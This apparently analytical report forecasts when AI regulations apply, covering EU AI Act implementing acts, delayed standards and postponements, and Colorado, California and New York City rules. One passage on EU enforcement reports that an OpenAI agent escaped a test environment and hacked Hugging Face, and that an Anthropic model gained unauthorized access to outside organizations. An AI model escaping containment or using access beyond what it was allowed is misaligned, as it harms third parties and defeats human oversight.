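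Five more implementing acts are optional. The Commission could use them to approve codes of practice for general-purpose models or for labeling AI-generated content, write common rules where a code or standard is missing or inadequate, and suspend a testing body that no longer qualifies.

The first of the two adopted acts came seven months after the AI Act entered into force, and the second came almost two years after. Neither had a legal deadline, but the second had a practical one, because the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. That act, on evaluations and fines, entered into force eight days later, on August 10 (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026)).

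The act on evaluations and fines also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The first binding order under the AI Act could therefore come well before the first fine.

Both adopted acts mainly govern how the Commission and its experts work, which may be why they avoided the long disputes that delayed the hormone criteria. Acts that define duties or who has them are more likely to be slow. The Commission has already missed a similar deadline for non-binding guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. They were due by February 2, 2026, but the Commission only began consulting on drafts on May 19, according to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act*.

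The new acts on lighter duties are the best test, because they have a deadline and will matter to many companies. The Commission must adopt them by August 2, 2027. The act on connected devices took 406 days from the first expert meeting to adoption. At that pace, the new acts would be adopted on September 6, 2027, five weeks late, even if work began on July 27, 2026, the day the Digital Omnibus entered into force. The objection period would last three months and publication would take about two weeks, so companies would see the final text around the end of 2027, or in spring 2028 if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period. The postponed high-risk duties for these products start on August 2, 2028, so companies would have about four to seven months to use the text.

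If the acts ran as late as the hormone criteria, the Commission would adopt them in spring 2031, and companies would have to meet the full duties for more than two and a half years before then. A delay that long seems less likely here, because manufacturers want these acts and will press for them, whereas some companies stood to lose from strict hormone criteria. But consumer groups may object to lighter duties, and Parliament has shown it will use its veto. The Commission will probably miss the deadline by a few months, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance of a delay of two years or more.

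A delegated act without a due date is harder to forecast. The General Court ruled against the Commission because the biocide law contained a clear duty and a date, and most of the AI Act's delegated powers contain neither. The Commission can therefore choose which work to do first. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news service MLex, describes an internal note from February 2026 that put the review of the computing-power threshold for general-purpose models among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk and to energy reporting. The closest US parallel is a law that says an agency "may" write a rule, and the Interior Department left many such powers unused.

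## The EU AI Act and its delayed standards

The EU has kept to the AI Act's timetable for companies that build general-purpose AI models, but it has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, by 12 to 16 months. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The first standard took about three years, which is normal, but the official timetable had allowed less than two.

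### From proposal to application

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached a deal in December 2023. They signed the Act on June 13, 2024, and published it on July 12. During this process they added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

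The EU AI Act took 38 months to adopt, compared with an average of 24 for EU laws outside emergencies. That is slow but not extraordinary for a contested digital law, since the DMA took 21 months and the GDPR 51.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. High-risk systems fall into two groups. One covers listed uses, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The other covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices.

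| Part of the Act | Original application date | Current date | Months from proposal to current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | 51 |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | 63 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 67 |
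| High-risk systems for listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 87 |

The wait between duties and penalties also differs by part of the Act. The chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025, six months after the bans. For general-purpose models, lawmakers left a year between the duties and the Commission's power to impose fines. High-risk systems will have no gap, because the penalties chapter already applies. A forecast of when the AI Act applies needs to specify the part, since the dates range from February 2025 to August 2028.

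### How a European standard is made

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act works the same way. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but leaves the methods for checking this to standards.

The process starts when the Commission sends the standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. The members of both bodies are national standards organizations. A committee of experts, who join through those organizations, writes a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the text. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which national members and anyone else with an interest can comment. The committee normally revises the draft in response, the national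 members vote formally on it, and the two bodies publish the standard.

A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*. The Commission first assesses whether the standard matches the law, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible, according to its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the company has to prove that it breaks the law. Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

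The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards European bodies sometimes adopt in full, says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. The standards for connected devices took almost 30 months from request to citation. Work on revising the European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade, according to Adam Leon Smith, who runs a website that tracks the AI Act's standards.

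### The standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested the standards on May 22, 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The request set a deadline of April 2025. The Commission's website lists ten areas for the standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and companies' quality management.

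The standards bodies had 23 months, and they had to start from a draft that was still changing, because lawmakers did not sign the Act until almost 13 months after the request.

When the Act was published in July 2024, a forecaster could have predicted that the standards would come too late for companies to adapt their systems. If the standards took three years from the request, they would be finished in May 2026, and the Commission would then need a few months to assess them. Companies could therefore expect to rely on them from about August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties were due to start.

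In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered, and how the standards fitted together. By April the standards bodies said the standards would be ready in 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. In June the Commission updated its request to match the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2025, which the bodies had already said they would miss. A new official deadline is a poor forecast if the people doing the work have already given a later date.

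The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have, meaning their internal procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining their AI systems. The last two dates in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

| Step for the quality management standard | Date | Months since the request |
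|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 22, 2023 | 0 |
| Original deadline | April 2025 | 23 |
| Draft for public enquiry | October 2025 | 29 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | July 12, 2026 | 38 |
| Commission cites it in the *Official Journal* | October 14, 2026 | 41 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives July 30 as the standard's publication date, while the Parliament's research service uses the October date of citation. The October date matters more to companies because the presumption of conformity began then.

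For this standard, the three-year base rate was off by two months and the official deadline by more than 14 months. However, this comparison makes the base rate look more accurate than it is, because this was the first standard to finish. The others were still in development in October 2026, so they will take longer on average.

The quality management standard took about a year to go from public draft to citation. At that pace, a draft has to reach public enquiry by early December 2026 for companies to rely on it when the postponed duties begin on December 2, 2027. For companies to have six months between citation and the start of the duties, as makers of connected devices did, the draft would have needed to reach public enquiry by about June 2026.

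### Why the work was slow

Smith gives three reasons for the delay. The standards are complex, and the bodies writing them had limited resources and little time. The committee had to reach consensus among an unusually large and diverse group. The Commission also asked for standards in areas where there was no established practice to write down.

In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes a committee of hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls it the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen. CEN and CENELEC also describe broad participation, but they present it as a strength. More participants may improve a standard while also making agreement slower.

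The lack of established practice also kept the committee from taking the usual shortcut of adopting an international standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The European Commission found it unsuitable because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different purpose from the quality management system that the Act requires, so the committee had to write a new standard.

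All these causes were visible before the original deadline. A forecaster who knew only that the subject was new and the committee large would have had good reason to expect the standards to take more than three years.

### The shortened procedure

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to finish the main AI standards by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finalize the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the wider working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and address the comments in the standard's next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*).

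The vote normally takes about two months, so skipping it saves little time. Leaving the comments for later probably saves more, because the committee no longer has to settle every objection before publication.

It is also the part most open to criticism. A standard has authority partly because the people it affects have agreed to it. Under the shortened procedure, most experts see the delayed drafts only after the small group has finished them, and national members can't check before the standard comes out whether the committee dealt with their comments. Smith reports heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation and governance, and describes a tension between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

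The standards bodies reply that the small group only consolidates existing drafts, that the public enquiry stays open to everyone, and that the measure is temporary. National members can still reject a draft at the enquiry stage, but rejection applies to the whole draft, so it poorly suits a member who objects to only one clause.

In July 2025, before the bodies adopted the shortened procedure, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the standards work. It also complained that the public could not see the committee's membership, agendas or minutes. The Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but that in a survey of the working groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration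 but suggested ways for the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)).

Hurried drafting could also cause delay later, because the Commission could refuse to give full effect to a weak AI standard, as it did with parts of the connected-device standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work and might have objected to the first AI standard, welcomed it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

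### The 2026 postponement

By November 2025, nine months before the first high-risk duties were due to start, no AI standard was finished. On November 19, the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, they would have started a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028.

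In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council replaced that mechanism with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These are the latest start dates that the Commission's proposal allowed. Companies can now plan further ahead than they could have if the start date depended on when the standards were ready. However, they may have to comply without standards if the standards are late again, which the earlier mechanism would have protected them from.

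Sources disagree on when lawmakers adopted the postponement. The Parliament's research service gives May 29, 2026, but according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope, Parliament and ministers approved it in June. The Official Journal dates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) July 8, which is the date to compare with the signature dates of other EU laws. The regulation was published on July 24 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun.

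The process took less than eight months from proposal to signature, compared with 38 for the Act. Postponing the connected-device duties was also much quicker than creating them. Forecasters should therefore not assume a date will hold just because little time remains to change it.

The Commission could not postpone the duties by itself because the Act set the dates, whereas the FAA needed only a policy notice to delay enforcement of its drone rule. If the negotiations had run a week longer, the high-risk duties would have taken effect with almost no standards in place. Companies that waited for the outcome took that risk, and those that prepared on time may have spent money earlier than necessary.

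The duties for listed uses now start 40 months after the Act entered into force instead of 24, an overrun of 67%. The duties for AI in regulated products now start after 48 months instead of 36, an overrun of 33%. The overrun for connected devices, counted in the same way, was 40%. The AI figures will rise if lawmakers postpone the duties again.

### Late guidelines and late authorities

Lawmakers did not blame only the standards. In the regulation's introduction, they also cited late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

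The delay in the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk matters because without them a company may not know whether it needs the standards. The Commission now has until August 1, 2027, to publish further guidelines for companies whose AI is part of a regulated product. Those companies' duties start a year later.

The Commission missed its deadline to adopt a binding template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Lawmakers then dropped that requirement, and the Commission now has to publish non-binding guidance, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

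Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that will supervise high-risk systems and the arrangements for approving the bodies that will test some of them. To ease the shortage of these bodies, the regulation lets organizations that already test products under other EU safety laws assess AI in those products, under certain conditions, until late January 2028. After that they need approval under the AI Act, which could create another bottleneck because the duties for AI in products begin six months later.

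The regulation also moves some supervision from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, which already oversees general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The first fine for many well-known AI products may therefore depend on whether the AI Office has enough staff, rather than on whether a particular country has an authority ready. Lawmakers urged the Commission to provide the staff.

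### Arguments for and against postponement

The argument for postponement is mainly about cost. Without standards, each company has to work out what the law requires and how to prove compliance, and authorities in different countries may judge the same system differently. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the August 2026 date was not worth the extra cost. Smith points out that when standards for connected devices were missing, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside testing. This comparison applies less to AI, because among the listed high-risk uses only biometric systems can need an outside assessment. Companies in the other categories would have faced uncertainty more than testing fees.

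The main counterargument is that the standards are optional. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson said that companies could develop high-risk systems without them, although standards would make it much easier to comply. If standards are missing or inadequate, the Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" that give the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

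The postponement also leaves more people unprotected, and for longer than 16 months. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system if the same type and model was on the market before the duties began, until the provider significantly changes its design. For example, a company launching a hiring tool in mid-2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the start under the original dates, but under the new ones it can keep selling the unchanged tool for years without meeting them.

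The standards bodies, the Commission and the member states all missed dates, and lawmakers responded by giving them more time. If those who missed the dates expect another extension, the new dates put less pressure on them than the old ones did. Lawmakers seem to have been aware of this risk, since they wrote that the Commission should have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays".

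By 2026, the original date would have been difficult to enforce because only one standard was close to completion, no guidelines were final and there were too few authorities. Lawmakers made the more avoidable mistake in 2024, when they set a date that did not allow for the time standards usually take.

### The first enforcement steps

The rules on general-purpose models could start on time partly because they don't depend on harmonised standards. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It relies on a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The code was also late, but only by about ten weeks. It came out on July 10, 2025, three weeks before the duties began.

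The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. On October 9, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The questions covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

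Euronews reported that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. If it opens the cases in December, that will be about four months after it gained its powers, the same as for its first DSA proceedings,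 against X. Its later fines on platforms came 13 to 28 months after it opened the cases, so a fine under the AI Act before 2028 would be unusually quick.

The Commission may not be able to impose a fine in these cases. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover the two incidents because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the first AI Act fine will have to come from a new investigation into a different case.

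## State and city AI rules: Colorado, California and New York City

Colorado, California and New York City have each adopted binding rules on software that helps make decisions such as hiring, and all three ran late. Colorado postponed its law by 11 months and replaced most of it. New York City began enforcing its law six months after it took effect. California's privacy agency finished its rules more than three years after its legal deadline.

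The table compares them with a California law that needed no agency rules and covers frontier models, the most advanced AI models. A law's formal proposal date is the day a legislator introduced it. The months since the previous milestone are in parentheses.

| Milestone | Colorado, automated decisions | California, automated decisions | New York City, hiring tools | California, frontier models |
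|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | April 2024 | November 2024 | February 2020 | January 2025 |
| Adoption | May 2024 (1) | September 2025 (10) | December 2021 (21) | September 2025 (9) |
| Application date | January 2027 (32) | January 2027 (15) | January 2023 (13) | January 2026 (3) |
| Penalties possible | Probably mid-2027 | January 2027 (0) | July 2023 (6) | January 2026 (0) |
| Months from proposal to application | 33 | 25 | 34 | 12 |

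### Colorado

Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act quickly and then spent two years revising it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, 37 days after its introduction. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in "consequential decisions" such as hiring and lending. Polis had reservations and asked lawmakers to improve the act before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

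That left opponents more than 20 months to lobby. Technology companies objected to the cost and the effect on innovation. Lawmakers failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session and tried again in a special session that August. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes how criticism stalled each of the new bills until the act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, proposed a delay. Lawmakers agreed to the delay even though they could not agree on what the law should require.

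Polis then convened a work group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, which delivered a draft in March 2026, according to StateScoop. Rodriguez introduced the replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that with the original, he was maybe a little ahead of his time.

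| Decision | Start of duties | Change | Notice before the old date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original act, May 2024 | February 1, 2026 | | |
| Postponement, August 2025 | June 30, 2026 | 5 months later | 5 months |
| Replacement, May 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 6 months later | 47 days |

The wait from signature to application grew by 53%, somewhat less than the 67% overrun for listed high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act. But this figure treats the old and new laws as one, and the replacement omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Companies must instead notify people that they use automated decision-making technology, explain its role within 30 days of a decision that harms someone, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. A 2024 forecast of when Colorado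 would regulate automated decisions can now be compared with a date of January 2027, but the duty of reasonable care was repealed before it applied.

The replacement also created a new source of delay, because it requires the attorney general to write rules by the day the duties begin. Section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets that day as January 1, 2027, whether or not the rules are ready, although Davis Polk treats the date as conditional on them. Late rules would therefore leave companies with duties but no detailed instructions. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department less than eight months and $46,190, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee.

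The department filed its draft on August 11 and planned to circulate a revised one by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026), but the revised draft is dated October 6. At the October 26 public hearing, business groups asked for more time, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for the rules' obligations to start at least 12 months after the final text.

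Attorney General Phil Weiser kept the date but offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind future decisions. The objection has some merit, since term limits require Weiser to leave office in January 2027, days after the duties begin.

### California

California took the longest to reach a formal proposal. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The measure also told the agency to write rules on people's rights to learn about automated decisions and to opt out of them. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals, calls this provision "essentially a placeholder". The agency therefore had to decide almost everything, including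 what counted as an automated decision.

The measure set a deadline of July 1, 2022 for a long list of final rules. But the agency first needed a board and staff, and it proposed its first package, which left out automated decisions, a week after the deadline. After the agency finished the package in March 2023, the California Chamber of Commerce persuaded a judge to block enforcement for a year. An appeals court reversed that ruling only seven weeks before the block was due to end.

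| Step for the automated decision rules | Date | Months since the ballot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approve the ballot measure | November 2020 | 0 |
| Deadline for final rules | July 2022 | 20 |
| Agency publishes an informal draft | November 2023 | 37 |
| Formal proposal | November 2024 | 49 |
| State approves the final rules | September 2025 | 59 |
| Duties for automated decisions begin | January 2027 | 74 |

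The agency spent 49 months before the formal proposal and ten months after it. The EPA rules that Pierce cited had a similar pattern. California law encourages agencies to spend longer on a rule before formally proposing it, because they normally have only one year to finish it afterward.

Board members also disagreed about the scope of the rules. They voted 4–1 to begin the formal process, with Alastair Mactaggart, who had funded the ballot measure, opposed because he considered the draft too broad. Companies lobbied against the draft, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency about the consequences for AI. The agency then removed the draft's references to artificial intelligence and narrowed its definition of automated decisions. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the final rules cover technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement, so an employer can avoid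 them if a qualified person reviews the output and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado also covers tools that only influence a decision.

The final rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to meet the requirements on automated decisions. Companies must finish risk assessments of existing activities by the end of 2027, and the first cybersecurity audit reports are due in April 2028.

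The agency gained its general enforcement power in July 2023 and 20 months later, in March 2025, fined Honda $632,500 for making privacy requests too difficult. A similar gap would put the first fine over automated decisions in September 2028, though one case is weak evidence for a forecast.

### New York City

New York City's law was the first of the three to be enforced. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. A council member introduced the bill in February 2020, and it became law in December 2021 without the mayor's signature.

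The duties took effect on January 1, 2023, only 100 days after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules explaining them. The department received so many comments that it wrote a second draft and held another hearing. In December 2022 it postponed enforcement until April 15, 2023. It published the final rules on April 6 and postponed enforcement again, to July 5. As with the FAA's drone rule, the legal duty began on time but enforcement started later.

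Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The others did not necessarily break New York City's law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a company with no posted audit is exempt or in breach.

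In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had received two complaints in two years. Operators on the city's helpline sent 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

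Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, so a regulator that waits for complaints will rarely act. No fine seems to have become public in the 29 months between the start of enforcement and the audit. If the city had started enforcing on time, the first penalty would probably not have come any sooner. The penalty for a first violation is at most $500, so even an active regulator would have struggled to make ignoring the law expensive.

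### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, but so far they have delayed penalties more than legal duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. Colorado postponed its AI act eight weeks later, after that threat had passed, so local opposition is the better explanation for the first delay.

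President Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. It created a task force to sue states, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to deceive people. The order alleged that Colorado's original law required companies to build in bias. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the law did not expressly require this, though it did require steps against discrimination. The FTC also missed its March 2026 deadline and was still taking comments on a proposed statement through July (FTC, 2026). A final statement would be the agency's opinion, and courts would decide whether to accept it.

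A lawsuit had a quicker effect. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over Colorado's original act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join on April 24, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado agreed to a pause, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of April 27 bars the attorney general from investigating or punishing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The pause also covers the replacement law, and xAI has until 28 days after the final rules to request the block.

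If Colorado adopts its rules on January 1, 2027, xAI files on January 29 and the judge takes three months to rule, the attorney general could punish only violations after about May 13. Until 2030, a company also generally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated, so the first ordinary case would come in mid-July at the earliest. The three months is a guess, and a ruling for xAI would extend the wait. xAI may instead drop the case now that the duty of reasonable care is gone.

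Congress could override state AI laws as well as delay them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by two House members. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had passed neither by early December. Like vacatur, these drafts add a chance that the duties stop or never start, which a forecast should include.

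### A law that needed no rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began to apply less than 12 months after it was introduced. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on January 1, 2026, even though President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws three weeks earlier.

California lawmakers could skip rulemaking because they wrote the duties into the statute. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier model developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only a handful of companies qualify, and several had already published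 similar safety policies, so they needed little time to prepare. Skipping rulemaking saved time, but lawmakers will have to pass another law to change the threshold if it becomes outdated.

Opponents had also already fought a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed exactly one year before signing SB 53. Counting from SB 1047's introduction in February 2024, the effort took 23 months, about twice as long as SB 53 alone.

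A law can also be delayed even if it doesn't require rulemaking. Colorado's original act allowed the attorney general to write rules but did not require any, and lawmakers still postponed it. The act regulated employers, lenders, landlords and many others, and gave them 20 months between signature and application to organize. For a state AI law, the length of that gap may matter as much as whether the law needs rules.

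## Base rates tested on these cases, and a worked forecast

For rules and standards not yet written, base rates would have been more accurate than the official timetable in all six cases where both gave a date. Once a text is final, the two methods usually give the same date. Neither method can predict that a court or a government will cancel a rule, which happened in five of the 16 cases in the table below.

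### Sixteen official dates

The test applies the same corrections to every case. If a law set a deadline for writing a rule, the base-rate date is the deadline plus 508 days, the average delay for significant US rules. The test uses the US figure for the EU and California too, because nobody seems to have counted delays there. For a technical standard, it allows three years from the official request. If the text was already final, the test keeps the official start date, because the GDPR, the DMA, the DSA and the backup-camera rule all kept theirs. The ePrivacy Regulation was only a proposal, so the test allows 18 months for adoption, the 2014–2019 average for EU laws agreed at first reading.

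Errors are in months, and "early" means that the predicted date was too early.

| Case | Official date | Base-rate date | Actual date | Official error | Base-rate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup cameras, final rule | February 2011 | July 2012 | April 2014 | 37 early | 21 early |
| Drone identification, final rule | July 2018 | December 2019 | January 2021 | 30 early | 13 early |
| Hormone disruptor criteria for biocides | December 2013 | May 2015 | September 2017 | 45 early | 28 early |
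| California automated-decision rules | July 2022 | November 2023 | September 2025 | 39 early | 22 early |
| Connected-device standards, citation | September 2023 | August 2025 | January 2025 | 16 early | 6 late |
| AI quality management standard, citation | April 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 | 17 early | 5 early |
| Connected-device duties | August 2024 | Same | August 2025 | 12 early | 12 early |
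| New York City hiring law, enforcement | January 2023 | Same | July 2023 | 6 early | 6 early |
| Colorado automated-decision duties | February 2026 | Same | Due January 2027 | 11 early | 11 early |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Same | August 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Act, high-risk listed uses | August 2026 | Same | Due December 2027 | At least 16 early | At least 16 early |
| Non-compete ban | September 2024 | Same | Never | | |
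| Click-to-cancel rule | May 2025 | Same | Never | | |
| Net neutrality rules of 2024 | July 2024 | Same | Never | | |
| AI chip export rule of January 2025 | May 2025 | Same | Never | | |
| ePrivacy Regulation | May 2018 | After July 2018 | Never | | |

In the first six cases, the base rate cut the average error from 31 months to 16, but four of the six forecast dates were still more than a year too early.

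This sample is small and hand-picked. Many of these rules are well known because they ran late or collapsed, which favors any method that adds time. In Atherley's count, US agencies met 47% of the deadlines that Congress set. Whenever an agency finishes within about eight months of a deadline, the deadline itself is a better forecast than the deadline plus 508 days. On a random set of rules, the official date would therefore have been closer at least 47% of the time. It is safer to treat the same record as odds, with a nearly even chance that the agency meets the deadline and a long delay if it doesn't.

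Base rates can also predict the time from proposal to adoption, for which governments seldom commit to a date. If we forecast one year for a contested US rule and 18 months for an EU law, the median error is four months across 11 cases: the backup-camera, drone, non-compete and click-to-cancel proposals, the FCC's four net neutrality decisions, the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act. Eight came later than forecast, including the camera rule (28 months late) and the AI Act (20 months late). The other three, all FCC decisions, came early. This list also leaves out proposals that were never adopted, such as the AI Liability Directive and the reporting rule for large AI models.

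Five of the 16 cases were cancelled, or 31%, well above the 18% that Carrigan and colleagues found. The higher figure probably reflects how the cases were chosen, so 18% is a better starting point, adjusted upward for a rule with obvious opponents.

### What forecasters said about AI laws

In August 2023, Samuel Hammond argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* that base rates mislead about Congress. Hammond accepted that Congress can usually be expected to do nothing, but argued that long quiet periods end in sudden bursts. The $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law, for example, passed about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Hammond expected some shock to prompt Congress to act on AI within 12 to 18 months.

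Hammond backed the argument with a public bet that a major AI law would pass by January 10, 2025. Hammond stood to win $400 if one did and lose $800 if none did, a bet that is profitable on average only if the chance of passage is above two-thirds. A law on any one of several AI topics would have counted, but Congress seems to have passed none that qualified.

The argument about bursts may still be right, but it implies only a small chance of very fast action, not a two-thirds chance. Hammond also cited Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, which gave a 75% chance that laws requiring human-like AI systems to disclose that they are AI would be in place before 2025, mainly because of the EU's AI Act. The last forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems* (2019) was 23%, and the site annulled the question. Lawmakers had adopted the AI Act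 by then, but its disclosure duties did not start until August 2026, so whether the laws were "in place" depended on whether the reader counted from adoption or from the start of those duties.

Forecasters did well on questions that had a clear answer:

- Schoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, asked for a date. The final community forecast was May 30, 2024, and the question resolved as May 21.
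- Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, drew a final forecast of 99%, and the Act did so.
- Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) asked whether publication would come before May 25, 2024. The last forecast was 16%, and the Act came out in July.
- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* asked about a federal AI law before 2026. The last forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

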